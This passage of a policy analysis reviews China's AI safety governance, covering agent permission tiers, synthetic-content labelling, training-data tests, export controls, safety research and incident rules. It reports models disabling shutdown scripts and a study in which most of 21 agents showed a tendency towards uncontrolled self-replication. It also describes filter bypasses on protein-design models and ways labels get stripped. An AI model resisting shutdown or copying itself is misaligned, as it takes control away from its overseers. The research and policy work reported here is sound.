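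The Opinions also divide an agent's decisions into three tiers: those only the user can make, those the agent can make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make by itself. If the hospital turned its triage assistant into an agent, it might let the agent send appointment reminders unprompted, require a patient's consent before it booked an appointment, and let only a doctor decide whether to send someone home. The ministries ask that the boundaries between tiers be clear, but do not assign particular actions to them. Geopolitechs expects that everyday product features such as automatic payments, deleting files and emailing customers will become regulatory questions as a result.

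Users keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions. This is easy to arrange for a reminder, but a final say that comes after a payment or a file deletion may be of little use, so it is safer to place irreversible actions in one of the first two tiers. The tiers also depend on the agent staying within its permissions. The ministries call for behavioural guardrails and verifiable records of what agents do to help ensure this, but largely as technologies to develop or explore.

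Geopolitechs describes the general approach as deploying first and governing along the way. It reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios overstated because people can still limit an agent's computing quota, credit and access, or shut it down. In version 3.0, TC260 cites reports of models disabling shutdown scripts, which make that confidence harder to share.

### Labels on a synthetic video

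In measure 5.2, TC260 wants AI-generated content to carry explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which machines read in the file's data. The labels should follow the content from creation through transmission to distribution. The measure addresses the risk, included in the 2024 list, that people cannot tell whether they are dealing with AI or where content comes from.

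Here binding rules came quickly. On 14 September 2024, five days after TC260 released the framework, the CAC published draft labelling measures for comment. The final measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which specifies what the labels must look like. Suppose someone uses a video generator to show a mayor ordering an evacuation, and uploads the result:

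1. The company that runs the generator puts a visible notice on the opening frame and near the playing area. Under the standard, the lettering must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, and the notice must stay up for at least two seconds.
2. The company also writes an implicit label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. It records that the content is synthetic, who provided the service and a reference number for the content.
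3. The uploader must declare that the video is AI-generated.
4. The platform checks the metadata. If it finds the implicit label, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader has declared the video, it says that the video may be. If it has neither but detects other traces of generation, it marks the video as suspected AI content.
5. The platform adds its own name and reference number to the metadata, so that investigators can follow the video's path.

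The operator of an AI generator may give a user a copy without the visible notice if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The operator must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge labels, or supply tools for doing so. The measures contain no penalties of their own, so the authorities handle violations under existing laws.

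The third case in step 4 is the weak point. Recording the screen with a phone creates a new file without the original metadata, and cropping can remove a visible notice. A watermark embedded in the picture is harder to remove, but the measures only encourage it. Once the labels are gone, the platform has to rely on detection, which will miss some fakes and flag some genuine videos. Someone who runs an open-weight video model at home can avoid steps 1 and 2.

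Labelling therefore works best against accidental confusion, as when a viewer mistakes a satirical clip for news. It is much less effective against what TC260 calls cognitive warfare, because propagandists have good reason to remove the labels. Labels do almost nothing to stop someone from using a synthetic face to fool a bank's facial recognition, although TC260 lists that risk in the same entry as unlabelled content.

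### The certificates, and who started what

TC260 also wanted digital certificates to identify AI systems that serve the public. It did not explain how they would work, but a certificate could let users confirm which system they were using and who ran it. The labelling measures do not require such certificates. The provider's name in the metadata partly serves the same purpose, but only for content and only while the metadata survives. In May 2026, the three ministries proposed exploring a related idea, registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and hold information on their developers, capabilities and compliance certificates.

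The 2024 framework deserves less credit for the labelling standards than Sheehan and Singer give it when they count them among the standards that carry it out. The CAC can hardly have written its draft in the five days after the framework's release, and the draft implemented earlier regulations that already required labels. A labelling standard had existed since 2023. According to Concordia AI, the CAC added a duty for platforms to control the spread of synthetic content and attach warnings to it. TC260's reference to "distribution channels" addresses the same issue, so the committee was probably recording work that its regulator had nearly finished.

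The framework is more likely to have shaped the grading standard than the labelling rules. The general idea of grading was older, but the five levels appeared in version 2.0 before TC260 recruited drafters for the standard. The standard was still a draft in July 2026, when the labelling rules had been in force for ten months. Sheehan and Singer observe that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. That would explain why the labelling rules, which affect what the public sees, became law sooner.

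## Data rules, safety research, talent and international cooperation

China already had rules on data, as it did on labelling, when TC260 wrote its 2024 proposal. It had passed a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law in 2021, before chatbots made training data a public issue. In measure 5.3, TC260 proposes that the state specify data security and privacy requirements for the training, labelling, use and output stages of AI. Labelling here means annotation, as when a worker marks a sample answer as harmful so that a model learns to avoid it.

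### Tests for training data

Three recommended national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 cover these stages. GB/T 45652 deals with the data for training and fine-tuning, GB/T 45674 with annotation, and GB/T 45654 with the security of generative AI services as a whole. TC260 developed GB/T 45654 from its technical document of March 2024, which gives the tests in figures:

| Stage | What the 2024 technical document requires |
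|---|---|
| Collection | Sample each source first, and do not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
| Training | Check at least 4,000 random items by hand, of which 96% must pass, and at least 10% of all the data by software, of which 98% must pass |
| Annotation | Keep annotators and reviewers separate within a task, and have a reviewer approve every safety annotation |
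| Use | Let users stop the provider from training on what they type, for example through a setting no more than four clicks away |
| Output | Put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, with acceptable answers to 90% |

Such tests matter more than the word "recommended" suggests, because providers of public chatbots must carry out a security assessment when they file.

The tests are much better at finding illegal content, much of it political, than at finding poisoned data. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) reads the framework as encouraging companies to screen training data and outputs for anything inconsistent with "China's core ideology of socialism". A filter can find a banned slogan, but poisoned data is harder to detect. If an attacker slips 10,000 tampered documents into a collection of a billion, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 4% chance of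 containing even one of them. The software check would cover roughly a thousand of the tampered documents, but would catch only those that resemble what it was designed to find.

### Why lawful data is hard to assemble

A developer also needs the right to use the data. DLA Piper calls this "an extremely challenging task" because Chinese data protection law relies mainly on consent, tightly restricts transfers abroad, and requires companies to tell people exactly which categories of data they process, for what purposes and with which third parties.

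A developer might want to train a model on ten years of posts from a parenting forum. The people who wrote the posts agreed to the forum's terms but not to AI training, and many have since abandoned their accounts, so the developer has no practical way to ask for their consent. The Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to process information that people have already made public, within reasonable limits, but what counts as reasonable for training a model is debatable.

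Foreign manufacturers may have trouble moving data out of China. DLA Piper warns that much industrial and production data may count as important data, which cannot leave the country without government approval. A German carmaker that wanted to train one maintenance model on data from all its plants might have to do the training on servers in China. The risk may be smaller than this suggests, because under rules that the CAC issued in March 2024, companies need not treat data as important when sending it abroad unless an authority has told them it is important or has published it as such.

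TC260 partly addresses this problem in measure 5.4, which calls for high-quality public datasets and copyright arrangements suited to AI. If the state supplies data with the rights cleared, developers will have less reason to scrape but will depend more on what the state chooses to include.

### Export controls on models

In 2024 TC260 covered export controls in a single sentence, in countermeasure 4.1.2 (f). The government has since proposed much more specific controls. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on 15 November.

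The draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. It would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data", according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Core data ranks above important data and covers data on which national security and the economy's lifelines depend. The same ban would cover high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

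Companies must register before they export any listed technology, a duty that applied immediately and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Exports include selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, passing control of its owner to a foreign party, and other cases the ministry specifies. The exporter names the recipient, destination, expected value and intended use. This comes close to the end-use tracing that TC260 proposed in 2024, although the recipient can still use the technology for something else after registration.

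Once the catalogue is final, the treatment of a restricted model will depend on how it reaches foreign users. A ministry spokesperson explained the distinctions to Xinhua:

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Export, which needs a licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence is possible |
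| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence or similar |
| Offers it through an app, a website or an API, an interface for other software | Not an export of model technology |
| Puts a light version on users' devices | Not an export of model technology |

The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This is backwards as a safeguard against misuse, because a bank in Jakarta needs a licence to install a restricted model on its own servers, while anyone can download an open one. The controls make more sense as industrial policy, and they give the state a procedure it could tighten later. Catherine Thorbecke argues much the same in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), saying that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow but is not doing so.

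The ministry also promised easier licensing for companies that have chips manufactured abroad, which supports supply-chain security under measure 5.5. In answers carried by the news site ifeng, it described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) treats the revision as a move in the competition with Washington. Both descriptions can be true, since the government has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 but had never proposed so many controls on large models before.

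Eight days after the draft appeared, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced that it had curbed the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

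This extends the exclusion of weapons data in 4.1.2 (c) to a field that TC260 left out of that paragraph. It also fits measure 5.9, where TC260 hoped for self-regulation beyond legal requirements, along with public education and a channel for complaints. Its effectiveness is less certain than in biology, because finding a bug to fix it takes largely the same skill as finding one to exploit it, whereas a model can write good software without knowing how to culture a virus.

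### Safety research

In measure 5.6 TC260 singles out one line of research, explainability, but does not say who should pay for it.

Legislators added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improves ethics guidelines (the subject of measure 5.4) and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers. The article also sets no budget for safety research, so a ministry could satisfy its research provision by funding more powerful models.

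Safety research at Chinese laboratories now extends well beyond explainability. Concordia AI reviewed papers these laboratories published between June and September 2025, several of which address risks that the 2024 framework counters weakly or not at all.

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario, a surge in demand threatened to overload the system the agent was running. In another, the agent's own operating resources shrank. The team recorded separately whether a model saw a need to act, formed the intention to replicate, made a working copy and checked that the copy had served its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The scenarios gave the models a reason to replicate, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. TC260 had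 placed self-replication in "the future" in 2024, a year before the laboratory measured it.

A team at the South China University of Technology developed a defence for open-weight models, on which most of the 2024 countermeasures fail. They trained a model to answer dangerous requests with something harmless and irrelevant, so it might respond to a question about building a bomb by explaining how to make coffee. If an attacker then retrains the model to comply with such requests, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down, which makes it useless to the attacker. The method beat other defences on several benchmarks, but an attacker who has the weights can keep trying new methods.

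Researchers from Peking University, Stanford and other universities used 429 known toxins and viral proteins to test models that design proteins. Their attacks got past the safety filters in up to 70% of attempts. The standards for chatbots barely cover these specialised scientific models.

China's closest counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them abroad. The member institutions do the research, which depends on their budgets. Companies are also adding their own capacity. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department.

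### Incidents and emergency plans

Of the two parts of measure 5.7, the emergency system has advanced further than the mechanism for sharing information on threats. The practice guidelines that TC260 issued on 22 September 2025 cover three types of incident, which Concordia AI describes as follows:

- content incidents, such as a model that produces illegal information or teaches hacking techniques;
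- data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and poisoning;
- cyberattacks on the AI system itself.

Providers rate each incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. A chatbot leaking many patients' medical records would be a level 2, or "major", incident. The provider would activate its response plan, contain the damage by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify the regulators. Afterwards it would audit what went wrong and update its manuals and training.

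The guidelines are not binding, but the CAC's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents are. Since 1 November 2025, most network operators have had to report relatively serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour.

A developer testing an unreleased model might find that the model has disabled its own shutdown script. Other developers would have good reason to want to hear about this near miss, but it fits none of the three types well. It would also rate low for severity, because no service failed, no business lost money and no member of the public was harmed. The guidelines are also written for service providers, and this happened in a laboratory. Chinese regulation has the same gap more generally. In a *Science* article summarised by Concordia AI, leading Chinese legal scholars and industry experts explain that the rules focus on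 providers and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models.

That would require the information-sharing mechanism. The guidelines formalise company reporting to regulators and include knowledge-sharing in the review after an incident. They do less to ensure that a warning from one developer reaches competitors who may be training a similar model.

### Training specialists

In measure 5.8, TC260 calls for AI safety education to develop in parallel with AI as an academic subject, and for schools and research institutions to train specialists in safe design, development and governance. This training could build on existing degrees, since the education ministry had approved China's first bachelor's degrees in AI, at 35 universities, in 2019.

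TC260 calls for more specialists in autonomous driving, intelligent healthcare, brain-inspired intelligence and brain-computer interfaces, but it sets no target for graduates and names no degree or responsible ministry. These fields are an odd selection for a document so focused on generative AI, and the list omits testing large models for dangerous abilities. The emergency guidelines probably create a more immediate demand for specialists, because they call for providers to maintain incident response teams and hold regular training and drills.

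### A voice for developing countries

In measure 5.10, the most political of the ten, TC260 wants a UN institution for AI and cooperation through APEC, the G20 and BRICS, and with Belt and Road partners and the Global South. It also wants to study an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more say.

China has since backed two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and has set up another organisation alongside them. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had told the UN in September 2025 that such an organisation could complement the UN's work, according to Concordia AI. The new organisation is closer to the alliance in measure 5.10 than to the UN institution, and its stated aim of closing the "intelligence gap" for developing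 countries has more to do with access to AI than with safety. The initiative that APEC's leaders adopted in 2025 similarly mentions security but mostly concerns development.

China argues that AI should benefit every country and that every country should help write the rules. This has obvious appeal for governments that will live with the effects of AI but have built none of the leading models. The United States has offered them little as an alternative. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said his country would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

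Critics see self-interest in the offer. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China's open models bring its technical standards to the Global South and widen the market for its chips. The October export draft lends this some support, because the Commerce Ministry promised members of the new organisation easier access to Chinese technology for joint capacity-building, sharing and rule-making. Countries that want the technology therefore have a reason to join, and then to avoid disputes with China. But Webster also gives more ordinary motives for open release, such as attracting investment and talent, and a chip shortage that makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve all their users themselves. A poor country can also benefit from a cheap model, whatever the supplier's motives. The more serious problem for safety is that the organisation's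 members will mostly be users of AI, while the most dangerous models will come from China and the United States.

The United States and China had held no official AI talks since May 2024. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the visit, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson was vaguer, speaking of promoting both the development and the governance of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

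In September the United States and China added a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could carry warnings like those that measure 5.7 was meant to circulate within China. In November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

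Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains why agreement between leaders may not be enough. Unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds, reconcile economic and security interests and authorise the next step, the endorsement of two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". China has some of the same trouble at home, where the CAC, the industry ministry and the Commerce Ministry each control part of AI policy.
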